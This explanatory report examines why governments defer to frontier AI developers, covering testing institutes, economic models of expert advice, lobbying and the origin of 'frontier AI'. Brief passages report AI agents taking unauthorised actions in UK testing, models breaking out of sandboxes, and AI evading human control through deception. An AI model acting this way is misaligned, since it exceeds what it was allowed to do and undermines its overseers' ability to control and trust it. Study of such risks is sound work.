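# Private-Sector Influence over Government AI Policy: Why Policymakers Defer to Frontier Developers

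## What it means for governments to defer to AI developers

Private-sector influence over AI policy is the effect that companies building AI have on what governments know, decide and write into law about it. It is strongest for the most advanced systems, because only a handful of companies build them and officials get much of their knowledge of these systems from those companies.

In one example of this relationship, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements on 5 May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions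 with reduced or removed safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) so that evaluators can find out what the underlying model can do.

The companies take part voluntarily. The same announcement describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government for testing and best practice, so one office both examines the companies' products and manages the government's working relations with them. CAISI exists to give officials a judgement of their own, but it can assess an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to hand it over.

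### Frontier AI, and who knows what about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven such models in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

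Legislators need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and they usually base it on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, though EU officials may also designate a model below it based on its capabilities. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. Sexton reports that at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold by June 2025, while a handful were thought to have crossed the American one. A company could therefore be building frontier AI under the EU's definition but not under California's.

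Information asymmetry exists when one side knows more than the other about the matter they are deciding. Car regulators face a mild form of it. The US road-safety agency can buy cars from a dealer, and it crash-tests them with dummies, measures the damage and publishes the results. An AI developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found, what went wrong when its own staff used the model and what it plans to release next. An official outside the company knows what the company has published and what users can learn from the finished product. Even if an agency closes this gap, it reopens because each generation of models resets the questions, as Sexton puts it. A ministry learns fairly little about a model released in autumn from an evaluation it ran in spring.

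### Deference, consultation and delegation

Deference here means that a policymaker adopts a developer's judgement in place of one the government could have formed or checked itself. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its new model gives no real help to somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus. The ministry consults the company if it listens, puts the claim to university virologists, runs some tests and then makes up its own mind, and it may well end up agreeing with the company. It defers if it copies the company's conclusion into its own risk assessment unchecked and acts on it. Parliament delegates the decision if it passes a law under which the company's own assessment settles whether the model goes on sale.

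Delegation is usually easy to spot because somebody has to announce it. In September 2026, for example, President Trump called on the leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. No statute transferred authority to the companies, but in practice they decide. Deference is harder to spot because a ministry's risk assessment carries the ministry's name whether its staff reached the conclusion themselves or took it from a developer.

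Consultation can also be hard to keep independent of industry in a field this small. When a House of Lords committee opened its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, it heard from four people: the chair of a government taskforce, the head of Britain's national AI institute, a Cambridge professor and the head of public policy at the developer Stability AI. The witness list of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) gives the professor's title as DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. Holding a chair named after a company does not make the professor its advocate, but the title does show how close independent experts are to the industry.

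The words "could have" in the definition of deference exclude cases where a ministry has no possible way of checking a claim. Such a ministry is ignorant rather than deferential. But what a government can check today depends on earlier decisions about its staff, money, computing power, access to models and legal right to demand answers, which together make up its state capacity. A legislature that withholds these makes later deference likely, even if no official ever chooses to defer.

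Regulatory capture is a further and more serious charge. It means that an industry has, by its own action, turned policy away from the public interest and toward its own. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic statement in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He reasoned that because the state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, every industry has cause to want that power on its side, and that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the two have been closely associated since.

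Deference and capture can occur separately. An official may adopt a developer's judgement that happens to be right, with no harm to the public. A company may also get its way through campaign money or a threat to move abroad, even if no one in government believes its claims. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business historian David Moss, which requires that regulation be diverted from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By that definition, an overworked official who copies a company's conclusion to save time has deferred without being captured, and a rule that suits the companies is not enough to prove capture.

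### How the dependence arose

Governments did not always have to ask companies what the best AI systems could do. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the present wave of AI, on two gaming graphics cards. Training a model at the European Union's threshold takes more than ten million times as much computation. Universities still produced ideas and graduates, but hardly any could pay for training on that scale, and many researchers moved to companies that could. None of the seven models on Sexton's list comes from a university or a government laboratory.

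Legal scholars had described the same predicament with other new technologies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the argument that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and that this is one reason they turn to the regulated industry's experts for guidance. Dickinson favours legislating less, on the grounds that rules written for a particular technology tend to favour the large firms that help to shape them, and that the ordinary law of fraud, contract and injury can handle most of what AI brings. Somebody who accepts the same diagnosis could equally conclude that agencies should hire more experts. These two positions differ on whether a government can ever learn enough, fast enough, for technology-specific rules to be worth having.

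In 2023 most governments wanted to act on AI quickly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following May its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and recommended that the government license the most powerful models. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where several developers accepted that governments should test new models before release. Less than a week later, members of Parliament questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, as part of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. Developers took part in each of the year's main events as witnesses, signatories or guests, at a time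 when these governments had little ability to test models themselves.

### The testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the investor Ian Hogarth chaired. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which took its current name in 2025. On its website, the institute reports more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the major developers provide this access before deployment under voluntary agreements.

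The American centre dates from the same year. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and it signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to fit its own priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre's core work of testing models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry stayed much the same, and that in May 2026 it still had no permanent legal status. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the White House was planning to have three of the centre's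 senior officials report to presidential advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, just as the centre took on a part in the government's new review of frontier models.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Union relies more on statute. Its AI Office, inside the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, which requires developers to produce technical documentation and lets the office adjust the thresholds. But legal powers do not by themselves give officials access to a model. ENISA, the EU's separate cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks.

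These bodies can find out things that companies would not necessarily have published. In April 2026 the British institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It published the result within a week of the model's announcement. In August its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a commentary from a transatlantic policy institute, governments want such work because they do not want to depend on the companies' own claims.

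The access behind that work proved fragile a month later. According to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, which suggested one company's decision more than a general withdrawal by developers. Then the White House asked both companies to keep their next models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

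Access then resumed. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but cautioned about being "reliant on someone else's technology". In November the institute was among the outside testers of the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The interruption was short, but it showed that a voluntary agreement lasts only as long as the developer and its home government want it to. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes much the same warning in July, after US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a time. Both times the US government was directing the companies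 rather than deferring to them, but Britain still depended on others for access.

### What evidence could settle

The questions to answer are whether policymakers defer to frontier developers, why they defer if they do, and whether their deference moves policy away from the public interest.

Deference is hard to observe because a government that checked a company's claim and agreed with it may publish the same words as one that never checked. The American centre stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, ABC News reports. Without the evaluations, outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with the developer's. Administrative records help somewhat. Budgets and staff numbers indicate how much a government could have checked, and lobbying returns and job moves indicate how often officials and companies meet, but not who persuaded whom. Comparing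 texts can show that a law contains a company's phrasing, but the drafter may have copied it, both sides may have taken it from a third source, or the company may have correctly guessed what legislators would accept.

Researchers use theory, interviews and experiments to study why officials defer to developers. Economists can work out when a sensible official would trust an informed adviser who has a stake in the answer, but not how many officials are in that position. Interviews provide details but rely on impressions. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences American policy. They treat industry's participation as an important part of policymaking that can also lead to capture. They report informed opinions about where capture happens, but don't measure how much any law changed as a result. Experiments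 on legislators can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who receives which message, but answering a survey doesn't reproduce the pressure legislators may face from donors.

Answering the third question requires a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the term is hard to define and proposes looking to the statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. That standard is mostly missing for frontier AI in the United States because, as Sexton notes, the federal government does not regulate the development of these models. Anyone who claims that companies have diverted federal policy therefore first has to argue for what the policy should have been.

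Case studies avoid some of these problems by following one decision from start to finish, and they are the best source of examples of governments overruling developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. That was not deference, but the Commerce Department was testing Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement in the same period, and one dispute is weak evidence of how either department routinely deals with developers. Older industries have decades of crashes, bank failures and smokestack readings to compare with what companies reported, a record that AI does not yet have. It is uncertain how far their lessons apply to AI, because new generations of models appear every few months, far more often than new generations of aircraft.

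## Why a policymaker would rely on an expert with a stake

An official who knows that a company wants light regulation may still do better by following the company's judgement than by ignoring it. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, mostly with small mathematical models in which a well-informed adviser talks to someone who must act on the advice. They had managers, doctors and lobbyists in mind rather than AI companies, but their models can show fairly precisely when deference does little harm and when it does a lot.

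### What an interested expert can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets up the basic model. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of talking and acting that neither side could improve on by changing only its own behaviour.

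Suppose the risk from a new AI model is a number t between 0 (harmless) and 1 (extremely dangerous). A policymaker, who initially thinks every value equally likely, must choose how strict to be, a number y on the same scale, and wants y to equal t. The policymaker's loss is (y - t) squared, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. The company knows t. Because it bears the cost of the rules, it would like strictness of t - b, where b measures how far its interest departs from the policymaker's, and its loss is the square of the gap between y and that level. Both sides know that b is 0.1.

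Without any advice, the policymaker's best choice is the middle, y = 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

The company cannot credibly report the exact risk, t. If the policymaker believed every figure, a company that saw a risk of 0.8 would report 0.7 to get the rule it wanted. If the policymaker expected this and added 0.1 to each report, the company would subtract 0.2, and so on.

The policymaker can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is "low" (below some value c) or "high" (above it). The policymaker then sets strictness at the average risk in that range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". The company will keep to this rule only if it is indifferent between the two messages when the risk is exactly c. Its ideal strictness there, c - 0.1, must therefore be midway between c/2 and (1 + c)/2, which is c/2 + 0.25. Solving c - 0.1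 = c/2 + 0.25 gives c = 0.7, so "low" leads to strictness of 0.35 and "high" to 0.85. At a risk of 0.7, the company would like 0.6, which is 0.25 away from each.

A more natural line at 0.5 would fail. The policymaker would set strictness at 0.25 after hearing "low" and 0.75 after hearing "high". A company that saw a risk of 0.55 would want strictness of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it would say "low". The policymaker could then no longer take "low" to mean a risk below 0.5, and the line would have to move up until the company had no reason to misreport which side of it the risk was on.

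"High" is fairly informative, because the company says it only when the policy that follows "low" would be too lax even for its own taste. But the company says "low" both for a harmless model and for one with a risk of 0.69, so a policymaker who hears it learns only that the risk is not in the top 30 per cent of the range.

The company also could not convey more by reporting "low", "medium" or "high". By the same indifference condition, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one above it, here 0.4. Three intervals would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the range is only 1 long. A third message becomes possible once b falls below 1/12, and a fourth below 1/24. If b reaches 0.25, the policymaker learns nothing from the company. This is Crawford and Sobel's general result: the expert reports only which interval the truth lies in, and advice is more informative when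 interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

There is always another equilibrium, in which the policymaker ignores whatever the company says and the company, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. Crawford and Sobel assume the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium available, which both prefer before the expert learns the truth. The calculations here make the same assumption, so they somewhat overstate the value of advice.

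With two messages, the expected loss is 0.031, more than 60 per cent lower than it would be without advice. The policymaker gets this benefit from a company with a known bias, without having to trust it to be honest.

### When letting the company decide beats asking it

Suppose the policymaker lets the company set the rule. The company always chooses t - 0.1, so the policymaker's loss is always 0.1 squared, or 0.010. That is a third of the loss from consulting the company and then deciding.

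Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed much more generally that somebody with authority does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. In the example, delegation beats consultation for every b below about 0.289, which includes every case in which the company's advice has any value.

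Consulting the company leaves the policymaker as exposed to its bias as letting it decide. With two messages, the loss from consulting is exactly b² + 1/48, where b is the size of the bias. The b² is the same loss the policymaker would bear if the company made the decision, and it arises in consulting because the bias makes the messages lopsided. The additional 1/48 comes from the messages' vagueness. A policymaker who knows nothing else can use the final say only to replace the company's precise decisions with crude ones.

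The policymaker can still do better than leaving the whole decision to the company. If the law sets a floor of 0.1 on strictness and leaves the company free above it, the loss falls from 0.0100 to 0.0087. The floor binds only when the risk is low, and in those cases it usually moves the company's choice closer to what the policymaker wants. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe this kind of restricted delegation, which excludes the most damaging choices and lets the informed party choose among the rest, as the standard theoretical answer to the problem.

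Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the person with authority worse off than delegating the decision fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A company that expects a veto proposes what will get past the official, so its proposal doesn't reflect everything it knows. The result assumes officials who have no information of their own, so it is not an argument against letting a well-informed agency block a release.

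Strictness in the example can take any value, but many decisions about AI are yes or no, such as whether a model may go on sale. For these, *Accept or Reject*, a paper on expert recommendations, shows instead that an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome by consulting the expert as by delegating to the expert. The expert recommends accepting the favourable cases and some unfavourable ones, but few enough of the latter that following the recommendation is still sensible. The more biased the expert, the more bad projects get through. An uninformed official will therefore approve the same models whether they weigh the company's recommendation carefully or rubber-stamp it, which is one more reason why deference is so hard to detect from decisions alone.

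### What an agency of its own is worth

In these models the policymaker cannot check anything, and so is ignorant rather than deferential. If the policymaker had a weak agency that could tell only whether the risk is in the lower or upper half of the range, it would set strictness at 0.25 or 0.75. The loss would then be 1/48, or about 0.021, whatever the company wants.

The table gives the policymaker's expected loss at four levels of bias.

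| Company's bias (b) | Decide with no information | Consult the company | Let the company decide | Rely on the weak agency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.021 |

At a bias b of 0.1, the company makes better decisions than the agency, even though the agency is unbiased. The agency does better once b² exceeds 1/48, or b exceeds about 0.144. At 0.2 the agency cuts the lowest loss available without it roughly in half, and at 0.3 it cuts that loss by three quarters. In-house expertise is worth more as interests diverge, and it may not be worth its budget when they are close.

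By the same arithmetic, if officials know only that the risk lies somewhere in a band of width w, letting the company decide beats acting on their own knowledge as long as the company's bias, b, is below about 0.289w. If officials halve their uncertainty, the bias worth tolerating also halves. Deference therefore makes more sense when a technology is new and little understood, and less as officials learn. With frontier AI, though, each generation of models can widen the band again.

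An agency can also be useful without replacing the company. If the company's bias is 0.1, officials who know which half the risk is in can set a floor of 0.1 for the lower half or 0.6 for the upper half and let the company decide above it. This reduces the loss to 0.0073, lower than under any of the other arrangements. Using the agency's finding and only asking the company for advice gives a loss of 0.015. At a bias of 0.2, the company's detailed knowledge adds almost nothing, since the loss is 0.019 with the best such floors and 0.021 with the agency alone.

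The table leaves out the years it takes to build an agency. A legislature in the top two rows could reasonably decline to pay for one. If the company's interests later move away from the public's, say because it has borrowed heavily and needs to release a model by a certain date, the legislature will be in the bottom rows without the staff to respond. A government that expects interests to diverge therefore has to pay for expertise while deferring still looks like the better choice.

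Dickinson, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, comes close to saying that the government cannot build a competent agency at all. On this view, legislatures and regulators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed AI rules would need, and the largest firms will shape whatever rules they write. In the model, this is a large b with no prospect of an agency, and the best response is a fixed rule that does not depend on the company's word. Dickinson's proposal is better than that row of the table suggests, because courts applying general law learn from cases after the harm has happened, and the model has no second period in which to learn. But the proposal's appeal depends on courts being able to remedy the harm afterwards.

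Dessein also identified cases in which the policymaker does best by handing control to an intermediary. Suppose that b is 0.3 in the example. The company then has nothing credible to tell the policymaker, and it would make worse decisions than a policymaker with no information. An intermediary whose preferences lie halfway between the two could still get a credible "low" or "high" from the company. Letting that intermediary decide reduces the loss to 0.066, compared with 0.083 when the policymaker decides without information. The weak agency's loss of 0.021 is still far lower.

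Ball (2025) makes a broadly similar proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, though without a formal model. Government would authorise and oversee competing private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and thinks that only the developers can take primary responsibility for work such as testing models against attack and monitoring how people use them.

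Certifiers would work like Dessein's intermediary only if their preferences were closer to the public's than the company's are. If developers can choose among certifiers, each has reason to pick the one whose preferences are closest to its own. Ball recognizes this danger and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and much of the proposal depends on them.

### Help for officials who already agree

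So far the policymaker has wanted something different from the company, but lobbyists spend a great deal of time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their aim is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as donated labour. Legislators care about more issues than they have staff to work on. A lobbyist who supplies policy analysis, political intelligence and draft text reduces the staff time needed to pursue one of those issues, so the legislator does more on it. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, because it adds to effort that the legislator was already willing to make.

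Suppose a senator sincerely believes that strict testing rules would give China the lead in AI, and has one aide covering technology, health and trade. An AI company sends the senator a draft amendment, a briefing on how testing works and a list of colleagues who might support the amendment. The senator's opinion has not changed, but the senator now has an amendment to work with. A colleague who holds the opposite view just as sincerely, but whose allies cannot afford a policy team, has produced only a press release.

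The idea extends to the oversight of agencies. Challenging an agency's decision is hard for legislators, who have little capacity for it and get little reward. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists subsidise this work too, by helping individual legislators who share their view of what the agency should do. Because challenges are hard to mount, an agency has reason to take them seriously, as a sign that ignoring them could bring a damaging investigation. A company that failed to persuade an agency's scientists could still reach the agency through legislators who already agree with it.

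The legislative subsidy changes how to read the table above, because every figure in it is a loss to the policymaker, whose aims are supposed to be the public's. When a legislator already shares the company's preferences, b is zero. The company can speak frankly and the legislator can follow its advice exactly, with no loss by the legislator's own standards, but the public's loss may be large. Even with good advice and honest officials, the result can be lopsided if one side can pay for much more legislative work than the other.

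A company's help to legislators who already agree with it is not by itself evidence of capture. Those legislators held their views when they were elected, and unions, charities and universities can help their allies too. The complaint has to be about an imbalance, so it needs evidence of who gives how much help to whom.

### Too much information

A company may also gain from giving the government more information than officials can absorb. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses "information capture" to mean controlling a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information that participants supply. In the United States, an agency proposing a rule must invite and consider comments before issuing the final version. Wagner argues that participants tend to send too much because Congress and the courts have failed to require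 any filtering of submissions.

In a shorter version published in 2011, Wagner points out that courts developed some of the doctrines responsible for this because they wanted government to decide in the open. When an agency has to show that it considered everything it received, people have a reason to send it more. The law also doesn't ensure that other participants can keep up. A company with forty engineers can produce a 300-page technical submission in a week, while an agency with two specialists needs perhaps a month to check it. A consumer group with no specialists has to take it on trust or drop out.

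Information capture works differently from cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel's expert is vague because the official would not believe precise claims. Wagner's participant can be precise, and every sentence may be true and verifiable, but the official still learns little because reading it all takes more time than the official can spare. The cheap-talk model cannot capture this problem because its messages take no effort to read. Forcing companies to disclose more is therefore a good remedy for vagueness, but it may be a bad one for overload unless the agency gains staff to read the documents or the power to require short, comparable ones.

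*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva, et al., 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments on AI rules work this way on their own.

### What the models leave out

The policymaker in the worked example knows the size of the company's bias, but real officials have to guess it, and it may depend on what they are asking about. A developer and a government usually want much the same thing, since neither gains from a model that helps thieves empty bank accounts. Their interests may diverge when a test finds something alarming three weeks before a launch, and only the company knows that this has happened.

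Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof studied this kind of uncertainty in a laboratory experiment. One participant played a manager who had to pick one of three projects, and another played a worker who alone knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project earned the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project earned the worker 120 and the manager 10, and a compromise earned each of them 80. The manager could ask the worker and then decide, or let the worker choose, either from all three projects or from only some of them. The experimenters varied how likely the fourth situation was.

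In the experiment, workers almost always told managers the truth when their interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, much as theory recommends. But the choice between asking and delegating had no significant, consistent relationship with how well interests were aligned, and managers often kept authority. Workers' advice was also more informative than the simplest theories predict. The experimenters suggest that a modest number of managers who take messages at face value may give strategic workers a reason to stay reliable in ordinary cases.

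A laboratory manager choosing among three projects is in a very different position from a minister, so the experiment is better evidence about the logic than about governments. Its results are still a problem for anyone relying on a company's record. A company that has reported accurately for years may have done so because it had not yet had anything it would benefit from hiding.

The expert in the model also knows t exactly, which no AI company does. Ball observes that researchers do not fully understand how their own systems work or how to control them. If the company could tell only which half of the range the risk lay in, letting it decide would produce a loss of b squared plus 1/48, always more than the loss from relying on an agency that knew the same. The case for deferring depends mostly on the company knowing more than the official could find out, not merely on its having built the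 product.

Companies also choose how much to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, modified the cheap-talk model so that the expert must spend resources to acquire information, and found that the expert then reports everything it has learned, because it has no reason to spend resources learning a distinction it would not report. If that is right, an official who asks a company whether it is hiding something may get an honest "no" and still be badly informed, so it would be more useful to ask which tests the company decided not to run.

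*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed but biased experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, hearing the second never helps. In theory, then, a panel of several frontier developers that all want lighter rules is no better than the least biased of them alone. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can bring out the whole truth, since each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations.

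Krishna and Morgan's model is the best theoretical argument for consulting a company's critics, but it assumes that both experts know the truth. A campaign group that has seen only the public version of a model has no basis for contradicting a claim about what happened in internal tests. Rival developers know more, and they may well check each other on a rule that would hurt one company and help another. They are likely to lean the same way on how strict regulation should be in general. Access for outside testers therefore matters to this argument as well as to the argument for an agency, because critics need information to check a company's claims.

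In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who must balance alignment, competence and diversity of view when choosing whom to consult. This is closer to a minister's position than consulting a single expert with a known bias. But the minister in such models knows what the advice is about. Everyone in the worked example agrees that t measures the risk, that 0.8 is more dangerous than 0.7, and that policy should be stricter when t is higher. With frontier AI, someone must first decide which abilities are dangerous and what counts as a high score, and the developers do much of that work.

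## How supplying expertise becomes authority over what AI means

Interpretive authority is the ability to define what a technology is, what it can do and what response it requires, in a way that others accept as their starting point. A company with this authority can determine most of what a policy debate is about, even if it loses the argument over how strict the rules should be.

Before a government can regulate advanced AI, somebody has to name it, decide which of its effects count as dangers, choose how to measure them and say which remedies are practical. Developers can come to influence these choices through a series of reasonable steps, without anyone lying. Suppose a ministry starts to worry about systems like ChatGPT. If its officials call them "chatbots", they will probably think of children, privacy and bad medical advice, and will want to hear from teachers and doctors. If they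 call them "frontier models", they will think of weapons and cyberattacks, and few people outside the developers and a small circle of testers can advise them. The developers already have tests for those dangers, so the ministry borrows them. When it later considers a rule that doesn't fit the tests, it asks the people who run them whether the rule could work.

Names also have legal effects. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of terms published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a nuclear missile system that passed through space without technically going into orbit.

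### Where "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe complained that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for the source. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, then searched newspaper and journal databases and reported the results in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023).

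OpenAI did not invent the phrase "frontier AI". In March 2018 *China Daily* quoted China's science minister on "frontier AI-related science issues", and a month later *CIO Magazine* wrote of "frontier AI research". Chinese researchers wrote the earliest journal articles Nerlich found, which date from 2019 and include one on medicine and another on finance. But in these uses "frontier" means little more than "cutting-edge".

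The meaning of "frontier AI" that governments adopted dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Eight of the 24 listed authors, including three of the six lead authors, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another developer. The rest came mostly from universities and think tanks. OpenAI published the paper on its website the day it came out. Four days later, three of the authors, all from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, posted a slightly different definition, in which the dangers had to be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security".

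On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum and gave "frontier" another meaning. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) defines frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Only companies that develop and deploy such models, "as defined by the Forum", may join. The four founders thus decided both what counted as a frontier model and which companies qualified as frontier developers. Their aims included safety research, best practice and sharing knowledge with policymakers. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation formed to help craft regulation.

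Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. The official definition, as UKTN (2023) reported it, matches GovAI's almost exactly. The three people who wrote GovAI's definition worked for a think tank, though they had just published a paper with colleagues at the developers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) quotes a later definition from the British technology department, which covers models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition is much closer to the Forum's and doesn't mention danger.

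A model that can help somebody make a nerve agent stays in the frontier category after better models overtake it if danger defines the frontier, but not if rank does. Under the rank definition, it may drop out just as it becomes cheap enough for anyone to run. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people trying to reduce extreme risks from AI, points out both the conflict between the two meanings and the danger from models behind the frontier.

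The guide also shows that campaigners outside the companies had their own reasons to use "frontier". Industry seemed to have converged on the word, so using it might make them sound friendlier to industry. It also appeared to be popular in Washington, where Democrats still had fond associations with John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier". The White House used the word in its document on the July 2023 company commitments. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank to which two of the July paper's authors belonged, used it in a submission to the White House, *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023). Officials took their vocabulary from a small network in which the developers were prominent, which is a weaker claim than Stilgoe's but still a significant one.

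The developers have not permanently fixed the meaning of "frontier AI". Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted laws would suit those models better. One example was a drug-discovery system that researchers had used to find more than 40,000 toxic molecules. They also said that their definition was too imprecise for regulation and that setting the exact boundary was not their job. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes specialised models, along with the agents and robots built on them, and sets no threshold for computing power.

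### Dangers, measures and remedies

Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". Less than four months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a similar class of "dual-use foundation models". The definition, which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces, lists weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The near-identical phrase suggests that the drafters had read the paper or drew on the same source, but they dropped disinformation and added radiological and nuclear weapons. The order dealt with discrimination, privacy and work in other sections.

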